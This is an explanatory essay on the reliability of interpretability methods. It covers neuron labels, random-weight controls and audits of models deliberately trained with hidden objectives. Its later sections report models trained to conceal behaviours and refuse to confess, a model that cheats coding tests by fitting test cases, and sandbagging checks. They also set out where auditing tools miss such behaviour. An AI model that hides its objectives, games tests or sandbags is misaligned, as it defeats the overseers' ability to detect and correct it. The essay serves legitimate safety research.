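Anyone who reads only the 20 strongest examples will find the label right 95% of the time, but it is wrong about 77% of the words that activate the neuron. Weighting each word by its activation, using the middle of each band, raises the share about cats to 36%. The label can also predict activation that doesn't occur. If the collection contains 500 words about cats, the neuron is inactive on 271 of them.

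Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post from September 2026, recounts how features that seemed precise turned out much vaguer on closer inspection. A feature labelled "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

Researchers can guard against this by also looking at weak activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) divides the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into ten equal intervals and draws random examples from each. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article about the same image model, also classifies images at different activation strengths. The images that weakly activated the curve neurons included edges and angles, which the article considers a natural result of how the model detects curves. It concludes that any second function would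 have to be rare.

### Labels that change with the dataset

A neuron's strongest activations also depend on which inputs researchers try. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through the language model BERT and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in the final layer. Those sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but when the researchers used a different dataset, the sentences that most activated the same neuron seemed to share a different one. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study against mechanistic interpretability.

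The researchers partly blame the usual collections of text, which cover only narrow slices of the sentences possible in English. For example, a neuron that responds to lists of people's names might get the label "football teams" after a search through sports reports and "film casts" after a search through reviews, and each label would be accurate for its own dataset.

The other cause is the geometry of BERT's activations. If a model gives similar sentences similar activations, the sentences furthest along almost any direction may resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction. A clear pattern among the sentences that activate a neuron most is then weak evidence that the neuron has a function. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which would expose both kinds of mistake if the datasets are different enough.

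Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They checked whether each neuron activated on all the inputs that its label described and on no others. They also intervened on the neurons to see whether the model used them to represent the concept in the label. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the interventions gave little or no evidence that the model used the neurons in this way. A label based on a neuron's inputs, like a successful probe, is no evidence that the model uses the information.

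### Systems that turn activations into text

Some newer systems don't use the list of examples. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher can ask such a system about the activations on a single prompt instead of relying on fixed labels for each neuron.

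A description can include facts that come from the describing model rather than the model under study. Suppose a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and the question is which country the activations represent. A describing model that identifies the topic will answer "France" because it learned the tower's location in training, even if the model under study didn't. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that describing models could do well on the usual benchmarks without access to the other model's internals. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's own knowledge.

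Accuracy on such a benchmark therefore means little by itself. If a system answers 80% of the questions correctly with the activations and 78% with only the prompt text, the activations contributed at most two percentage points. The same comparison would be useful for neuron labels, since a language model can write a plausible phrase for almost any list of sentences.

### The cat and car neuron

A well-known dispute about a label concerns neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described the neuron as responding to unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their description, "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

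Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated functions. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. This does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. If that is right, describing what a neuron does may require a list rather than a short phrase.

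On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples, including his own. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, Cammarata describes opening a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asking, for a few seconds, what one thing they might show. He decided that 4e:55 detects a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

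The neuron's response to other objects supports him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. The description "cats and cars" doesn't predict any of these responses. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron doesn't fire for a snail's shell or a dobermann's face.

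The dobermann is a less comfortable example than the snail. Dobermanns have wedge-shaped heads, so a person who knew only the phrase "V shape" might well have predicted that the neuron would fire. Anyone who already knows the activations can decide afterwards what counts as a V. A fair test would have people sort new images by whether they contain a V, without seeing the activations, and would include images on which the two labels disagree:

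| Image | "Cats and cars" predicts | "V shape" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's face from the front | Active | Active |
| Curled-up cat with its face hidden | Active | Inactive |
| Corner of a pool table | Inactive | Active |
| Snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive |

The pool table counts against "cats and cars" as a full description. Testing the neuron on curled-up cats, or on cars photographed squarely from the side, would show whether "V shape" is enough. If the neuron responds to them too, it detects something about cats and cars besides the V. The test should also include cat legs, which are in the original description but don't obviously form a V. The images should come from the whole range of activations and from more than one dataset. In a dataset of pet photographs, a V detector could easily be labeled "cat faces", the mistake Bolukbasi and colleagues warn about.

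A more precise version would compare a cat's face with a plain drawing of a V at the same size, angle and contrast. If the activation were 4 for the drawing and 9 for the face, the V alone would account for less than half of the response.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. Head Topics reports that Cammarata now accepts that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and describes the V as the feature they share. This makes the two labels easier to reconcile. "V shape" may better describe what activates the neuron, while "cats and cars" may better describe what later layers use it for. Researchers could test the second idea by ablating the neuron and measuring whether the model gets worse at recognising cats, cars, or pointed things in general.

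### Why neurons might have one theme

Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of what the neuron detects might take it for an arbitrary mixture.

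He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original model, but he reports that 99 to 100% were in the improved one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret, though neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. He concludes that the original looked incoherent because of weak tools and faults in its architecture, rather than superposition.

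If a neuron has a theme, a short label can be accurate, but it's easy to find a theme for a list after reading it. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded text and on some Bengali. When he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words. That check could easily have failed, so it is good evidence for the theme. Another of his examples, a neuron for "a sense of righteousness" when a bargain works better than an expensive alternative, is much harder to check because people will disagree about which sentences express it.

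Researchers can test how often a labeller finds a theme in unrelated examples by mixing the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and asking the labeller what they have in common. If it finds a single theme in 60% of these mixtures, then finding one in 90% of real neurons is weaker evidence than it seems that each neuron responds to a single theme.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. The audit looks at neuron poles, where a pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says it is easy to build an imperfect tool for such an audit.

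According to a footnote, the shares depend on where the auditor sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron's strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones also concern other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons in the sample he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but the sample was small and he considered only strong activations. The neuron in the invented table about cats would pass an audit of its strongest 20 activations but fail an audit of all 1,000.

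Cammarata contrasts the 90% with the 2023 OpenAI project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and it counts whole neurons. A neuron with positive activations on cats and negative ones on tax law would count as one neuron with two unrelated jobs, or as two poles with one job each.

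The standard also changed. In 2023, a neuron counted only if a machine-written label predicted its activations well enough, so a neuron with a clear job could fail because GPT-4 described it badly. The audit's test is whether a pole has one main job, so a pole can pass even if its label predicts many of its activations poorly.

Cammarata has also rechecked GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that he used modern AI tools and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The model hasn't changed, so the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Scoring the new labels by the 2023 method would show how much comes from each.

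### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata concedes in a footnote that the definition affects the numbers, but he doesn't think much depends on it and cares more about why things share a neuron.

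How much an incomplete label matters depends on its use. A researcher exploring how a model handles sea voyages is little affected if the label for the *Titanic* neuron omits its response to steam engines. But someone reading through labels to check that a model has no dangerous tendencies could be seriously misled, because a tendency might lie in a response that the label leaves out.

Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is far-fetched, but correct labels for every neuron would still leave combinations of neurons unexplained, and there are a great many of them. The neurons of GPT-2 XL alone form about 47 billion pairs, and a model uses far more than two neurons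 for each token.

Cammarata is more optimistic about this. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he argues that each explanation constrains the ones around it, as in a crossword, so the work gets easier as more explanations are filled in. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs. If he is right about the constraints, a wrong label should show up as a conflict with the neuron's neighbours. This is plausible, but a crossword has a known grid and one intended solution, whereas the small XOR networks had many explanations that passed every test.

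Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises what two other critics told MIT Technology Review or wrote about the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the tests by Huang and colleagues, considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

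Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they measure different things. A pole counts towards the 90% if it has one recognisable function. To understand the model's inner workings, researchers would also have to know how earlier neurons produce the pole's activation, what later neurons do with it, and how the whole network reaches an answer. Hilton's figure is hard to check because researchers have not agreed on a unit for measuring how much of a model people understand.

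Cammarata has accepted part of the criticism. According to Newsroom America, he said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. He and his colleagues planned to publish technical results on modern language models. To answer Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, those results would have to include how well the labels predict weak activations on text the labellers had not seen.

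## Tests in which the right answer is known beforehand

Nobody can directly check an estimate like Hilton's 0.01%, but researchers can test their methods on systems where they already know the right answer. A network with random weights contains no learned mechanism, so any that a method reports is a false positive. Researchers can also plant a mechanism or behaviour and see whether a method finds it.

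### A dead salmon and an untrained language model

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what they were feeling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the standard analysis of the time found areas in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations.

The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 500 will pass. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each place containing only noise then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of passing, and the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5%.

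The same paper describes an AI counterpart, in which the researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Searching the activations without correcting for the number of tests turned up patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. These correlations are weak, and the correction should remove them.

A probe's result is harder to dismiss, because a probe trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance, even on sentences not used in its training. This is probably because random layers scramble words without erasing them. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn which ones go with good reviews. The activations therefore contain information that can be used to predict sentiment, even though the network has not computed anything about sentiment.

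To catch such cases, the researchers ran the same probe on the trained network and on 100 random ones. They calculated

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + 100}$$

where $k$ is the number of random networks on which the probe does at least as well as on the trained one. If $k$ is 3, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

With 1,000 sentences, the probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer gave significantly better results than the random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did.

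In a further experiment, researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. This time they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the last layers of the trained model did clearly better. The trained layers therefore add something to the model's representation of location, but much of that representation is already in the embeddings.

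A layer that does no better than random networks may still contain the information. The comparison shows only that a probe's ability to read information doesn't prove the model computed it. What the comparison tests depends on what the researchers randomise. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest tests what the later layers add. The paper includes such comparisons in a proposed procedure for reporting findings.

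### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

Labels for features have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, and others used Pythia's weights from before its first training step. As a control, the researchers ran the trained models on random noise in place of the embeddings.

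A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model then read each label along with text in which some tokens were marked, and judged whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For the largest model, label scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. For the smallest model, labels scored lower on random weights than on trained ones. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar for trained and random weights. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text very poorly with or without an autoencoder.

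The labels for the random networks were often accurate. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activation, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to "cat", and "the word cat" is then a perfect label. To measure how far features went beyond single words, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

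Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different words has 3 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise in this way. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy is evidence of abstraction only if the labels also predict the activations well.

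A good label score therefore shows that a feature has a describable pattern, but not that the model learned it. Random weights don't always do as well as trained ones, though. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of models trained on chess games, in which sparse autoencoders found far more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. They suggest that language is different because individual words are rare and already carry meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork doesn't have to correspond to anything rare in the input.

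### Whether a model's explanation reuses the cause of its answer

Random weights are a suitable comparison for testing whether a model learned anything, but many claims are narrower, such as that a particular piece of information influences a particular output. Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested one such claim in *What Would Falsify It?* by planting a cause and then asking models to explain its effect.

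The models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions twice, once with and once without an added sentence: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." The named option was always wrong. In the three main models, which have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the sentence raised the share of answers choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points.

The models then had to complete the sentence "Why did you choose (X)? Because". They attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of cases.

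The model may omit this information because it constructs its explanation from the answer alone, or it may use the information that led to the answer without mentioning it. The text looks the same either way, so Eftekharizadeh examined the activations.

One experiment copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained. This changed the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed them by 0.189, so almost the whole effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of what they represented. The 0.194 change is therefore little evidence that the explanation uses what the answer used.

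In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the activations that represent which option the expert named. These directions accounted for 94 to 97% of the variation in new examples. Eftekharizadeh then erased them and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved towards what they would have been if the expert had named another option. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was clearly above zero but only 0.28% of the effect of changing the sentence.

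Two controls tested whether that effect was related to the expert's choice. The first was a random direction with the same overall geometry as the model's activations, and the real direction had a larger effect in all three runs. For the second, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels recording which option the expert had named, separately for each training example, and fitted a direction to the scrambled data by the same procedure. This direction could not represent the expert's choice, but erasing it still reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. That missed the threshold set before the test, which was clearly less than half.

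The result would have looked positive if the random direction had been the only control. The scrambled direction was a better control because it came from the same fitting procedure, which can pick up directions that affect the output for unrelated reasons. It isn't perfect, since scrambling also changes which pairs of options appear together in the data.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion in one version of the test, which replaced the activation along the direction instead of erasing it. But the replacement changed the activations about three times as much along the real direction as along the scrambled one, so the real direction's larger effect may be due only to the size of the change. Also, which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer change together in this design, so their effects cannot be separated.

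### Why a failed control means "not established"

Suppose a metal detector beeps over a patch of beach, then beeps almost as loudly over a tray of sand that we know is empty. The first beep is no longer good evidence of a coin, but a coin may still be under the beach. Similarly, the scrambled direction undermines the evidence that the explanation uses the expert's choice, without showing that it doesn't.

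Eftekharizadeh erased one direction at one position in one layer. The explanation could still depend on the expert's choice through other layers, through untested components, or in a form that no single direction captures. The conclusion is therefore only that these experiments did not establish that the choice influences the explanation.

To conclude that the influence is absent, a researcher would also need to show that the test would have detected it. This requires trying the test on a system where the influence is known to exist, which is one reason to build systems with known mechanisms.

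### The microprocessor and networks with known circuits

The best-known precedent again comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common methods for studying brains to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours. Engineers designed the chip, so people know how it works at every level, from its 3,510 transistors upwards.

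"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that disabled the transistors in a simulated chip one at a time. Without certain transistors, the chip could no longer run one game but could still run the others. Each of these transistors is part of a general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds numbers, and a game fails if it needs that circuit. Someone who didn't know how chips work might have wrongly concluded that they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor". The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game depended on, but that isn't enough to infer what each transistor does.

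The other methods also found patterns in the chip's activity, but did not reveal how it processes information. This shows that a method can produce orderly, repeatable results on a system without explaining it. A microprocessor is very unlike a trained network, so the same methods won't necessarily fail on language models.

Transformers with known mechanisms are closer to the models researchers want to explain. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Miller's and Shi's teams used these transformers as test cases. Miller's example showed that even a known program may not determine which connections belong to the circuit.

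Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on trained weights. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues introduced in 2024, was designed to reduce this difference. Its networks are trained in the ordinary way, but with interchange interventions added so that chosen components do assigned jobs and the others don't affect the output. The circuit is therefore known, and the weights look more like those of an ordinary network.

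The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2025), compares methods on several tasks and models. The best methods for finding circuits were those that estimate each connection's importance or learn which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search was best at finding where a model stores a variable, and sparse autoencoder features did no better at this than ordinary neurons. MIB includes a network from InterpBench, but most of its models are ordinary language models whose true circuits nobody knows. For those, the benchmark has to rely on scores similar to faithfulness, so a high rank shows that a method does well on the field's accepted tests but doesn't establish that it found the true circuit.

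### Audits of models with a planted behaviour

In large models, researchers usually plant a behaviour instead of a mechanism. They train the model to behave in a certain way, then ask investigators to identify the behaviour. Researchers can check whether the investigators are right about the behaviour, but not whether they are right about the circuit behind it, because nobody knows which neurons the training changed to produce the behaviour.

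Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential early test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. (A reward model is a program that rates a language model's answers during training.) Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective, and three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches through the training data. The team that failed could only converse with the model. The result shows that such an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often.

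Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. They trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or opposing AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. All received further training not to confess, in a milder or a stricter form, for a total of $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

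The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most useful tools did not use the model's internals. In one, a helper model wrote many different openings of texts for the model to continue without the usual chat format, and success rose to 58.0%. With a helper model's assistance, making the model write the user's next message raised success to 53.2%, and supplying the first words of the model's answer raised it to 51.6%. Without a helper model, none of these three techniques did better than conversation with the model.

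Tools that use the model's activations helped on only some of the models. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stricter training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, though they helped in particular cases. On the easier models that oppose AI regulation, for example, they raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, while other tools reached 14 or 15.

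Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fit only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Some tools were misleading. When the agent steered models towards honesty, they often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and overall success fell to 22.3%.

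These success rates all come from models that have a hidden behaviour, so they don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The agent also gets ten guesses per run, which makes success easier than it would be for an auditor who has to commit to one.

### Planted decision rules

If a model reveals the behaviour in conversation, an audit can succeed with little help from the tool that examines the model's internals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate the tool's contribution from what the conversation reveals. They trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts, for instance "yes if the car is red and was built after 2010".

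A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to explain them falsely by citing irrelevant facts, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then tried to predict the model's other decisions. Guessing would be right about half the time, because the rules gave a yes in about half of cases.

| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
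|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

If the model explained itself truthfully, asking it was the best method. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching consistently helped. Gradients measure how strongly the decision would respond to a small change in each fact, and relevance patching is a more refined estimate of how much each fact contributed. The improvement was larger when Zhong and colleagues scored how well the agent identified the relevant facts, regardless of exact thresholds. On that measure, in the models with no explanation, the agent scored 78.4 out of 100 with relevance patching, compared with 61.6 with the ten decisions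 alone.

The other tools mostly responded to the wrong thing. The logit lens, for example, reads a middle layer's activations as though they were the model's final output. The score it gave a fact depended largely on which fact it was and hardly at all on whether the rule used it. The tool detected that the model was processing the car's colour, which the model does whether or not colour affects the decision.

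Even the successful tools added only a few percentage points. A simple program built for decision-tree rules, which averaged over trees that fitted the ten decisions, reached 77.1% without access to the model's activations. With false explanations it reached 78.5%, nearly the same as relevance patching, so knowing what kind of rule to look for helped about as much as the best tool for examining the model's internals.

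### How much depends on the way a behaviour is planted

Two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in how easily a tool reveals the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk mostly showed it about equally often.

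Each tool's performance still varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Shuffling the order of the training data made much less difference, so chance in training does not explain the variation.

In one method, meant to imitate how a quirk might arise naturally, the researchers altered part of the data in one of the model's original training stages instead of adding training at the end. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were also harder to interpret, on average, than directly trained models. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on the imitating models, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained ones.

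Szablewski and colleagues also found that tools worked best when they could compare the trained model with the original. This makes the task much easier because most of what the two models share is unrelated to the quirk. A behaviour that emerged gradually during a model's main training may have no such original to compare with.

### From planted behaviours to ones that arose in training

The usual worry is that planted behaviours are too easy to find. Training a finished model on a narrow set of examples can leave a strong trace of the subject in its activations, even on unrelated text. If planted behaviours are easier to find, a tool that fails on one will do no better on a natural behaviour. Zhong and colleagues make this argument about Pando, whose rules are simple and whose facts appear openly in the input.

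That argument assumes that the trained models are otherwise normal. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that many are not. They list eleven earlier projects that planted behaviours. All of them checked that the behaviour was there, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

In 80 of the Pando models that had no training in explanation, conversation quality had dropped to 86% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural the models' reasoning looked had dropped to 47%. Retraining on the same 80 rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to become more useful in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Among 19 models from the suite by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens again worked better on those that had kept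 more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

These are correlations, so the damage may not have caused the tool to fail. They still weaken the claim that Pando sets a lower limit on how hard real auditing is, because some of the tools might do better on undamaged models. Sparse autoencoders may have had a further disadvantage in Pando and AuditBench because their dictionaries came from the original models and might lack features for what later training added.

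Narrow training can leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find, but it can also damage a model in ways that make the behaviour harder to find. Because these possible biases work in opposite directions, simply lowering a success rate cannot correct for them.

Wang, Bau and Wallace propose reducing the damage by averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

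The behaviour is at full strength when $q = 1$ and gone when $q = 0$, so researchers can look for a value of $q$ that keeps the behaviour and most of the model's normal abilities. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways. A tool that finds a behaviour however it was planted is more likely to find one that nobody planted. If it works for only one training method, it may be detecting traces of that method.

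Neither remedy gives researchers a large model whose naturally learned mechanism they already know. The closest examples are tiny networks, such as those that learned modular addition. Nobody planted the algorithm in these networks, and researchers can check every weight. Even so, the accepted account of how they combine the two numbers changed more than once.

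## What interpretability can support in safety assessments

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it could do serious harm. Interpretability researchers might inform that judgment by claiming that the model represents a conversation as a test, or that it has no mechanism for deceiving the people who oversee it. One good experiment can support the claim about the test, but the claim about deception is much harder to support because it covers every part of the model and every input.

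### Presence and absence

Let $D(c, x)$ mean that a set of components $c$ carries out a deception on input $x$. The model contains a mechanism for deception if this is true of at least one pair:

$$\exists\, c, x : D(c, x)$$

If researchers find such a pair, alter the components and see the change they predicted, and if controls rule out side effects, they have good evidence for the claim. They don't need to understand the rest of the model. The model contains no such mechanism only if every pair fails:

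$$\forall\, c, x : \neg D(c, x)$$

A universal claim about a model's safety is false if it has even one exception, which could involve components nobody has studied or an input nobody has tried. Compact proofs cover every input, but so far only for the accuracy of very small networks. Labelling neurons would not be enough to establish such a claim either, even if Cammarata is right that most neuron poles have one main function.

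Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks how researchers who found no circuit for deception would know that they hadn't missed one. He also asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

One reader replied that 99.9% would be enough, because people could run only the part they understood. Another answered that explanations so far had accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts they dealt with. Another problem raised in the same discussion is one of principle, since many pieces that make sense individually might do something unexpected together.

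### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the audit would have found a fault. Suppose, as an illustration with invented figures, that 10% of models have a dangerous fault. The audit finds 70% of the faults that researchers plant to test it, and it raises a false alarm in 10% of sound models. If it works equally well on real faults, the results for 1,000 models would be:

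| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound models | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All models | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 models with a clean result, 30 are faulty:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.03}{0.84} \approx 3.6\%$$

The clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 3.6%. That is useful, but one in 28 models with a clean result still has the fault. An alarm raises the probability to only 44%, because sound models are so much more common that they produce more alarms than faulty ones.

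The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. If half of all models were faulty, a clean result would leave a 25% chance of a fault. The answer also depends on whether planted faults resemble real ones. If the audit caught only 35% of real faults, a clean result would leave a 7.4% chance of a fault under the original starting estimate. A drop to 35% is plausible, because success rates in AuditBench varied a lot with how researchers had trained the models.

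A second clean audit with the same error rates would lower the 3.6% to about 1.2% if its errors were independent of the first audit's. If both audits missed exactly the same faults, the second clean result would give no further evidence about those faults. A single audit with the same rate of false alarms would have to catch about 99.2% of faults to reach 0.1%.

### 300 trials without a failure

Developers also test models on random samples of inputs. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a model completes 300 random trials without a failure. If it fails on a share $p$ of such inputs, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

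$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1\%$$

For large samples, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of one in a million would require about three million trials. A model that fails on 0.5% of inputs would pass all 300 trials 22% of the time. If it received a million similar requests a day, it would fail on about 5,000 of them.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample. If the model fails only when a request contains a rare phrase, and that phrase never appears in the sampled population, the model could pass any number of trials and still fail every time the phrase is used.

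Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models and the tests Anthropic ran on them, contains a real sample of this size. To check whether the model was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) on tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic took 300 random transcripts from automated cybersecurity tests, and 500 from chemical and biological tests of a version without the usual safeguards. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging.

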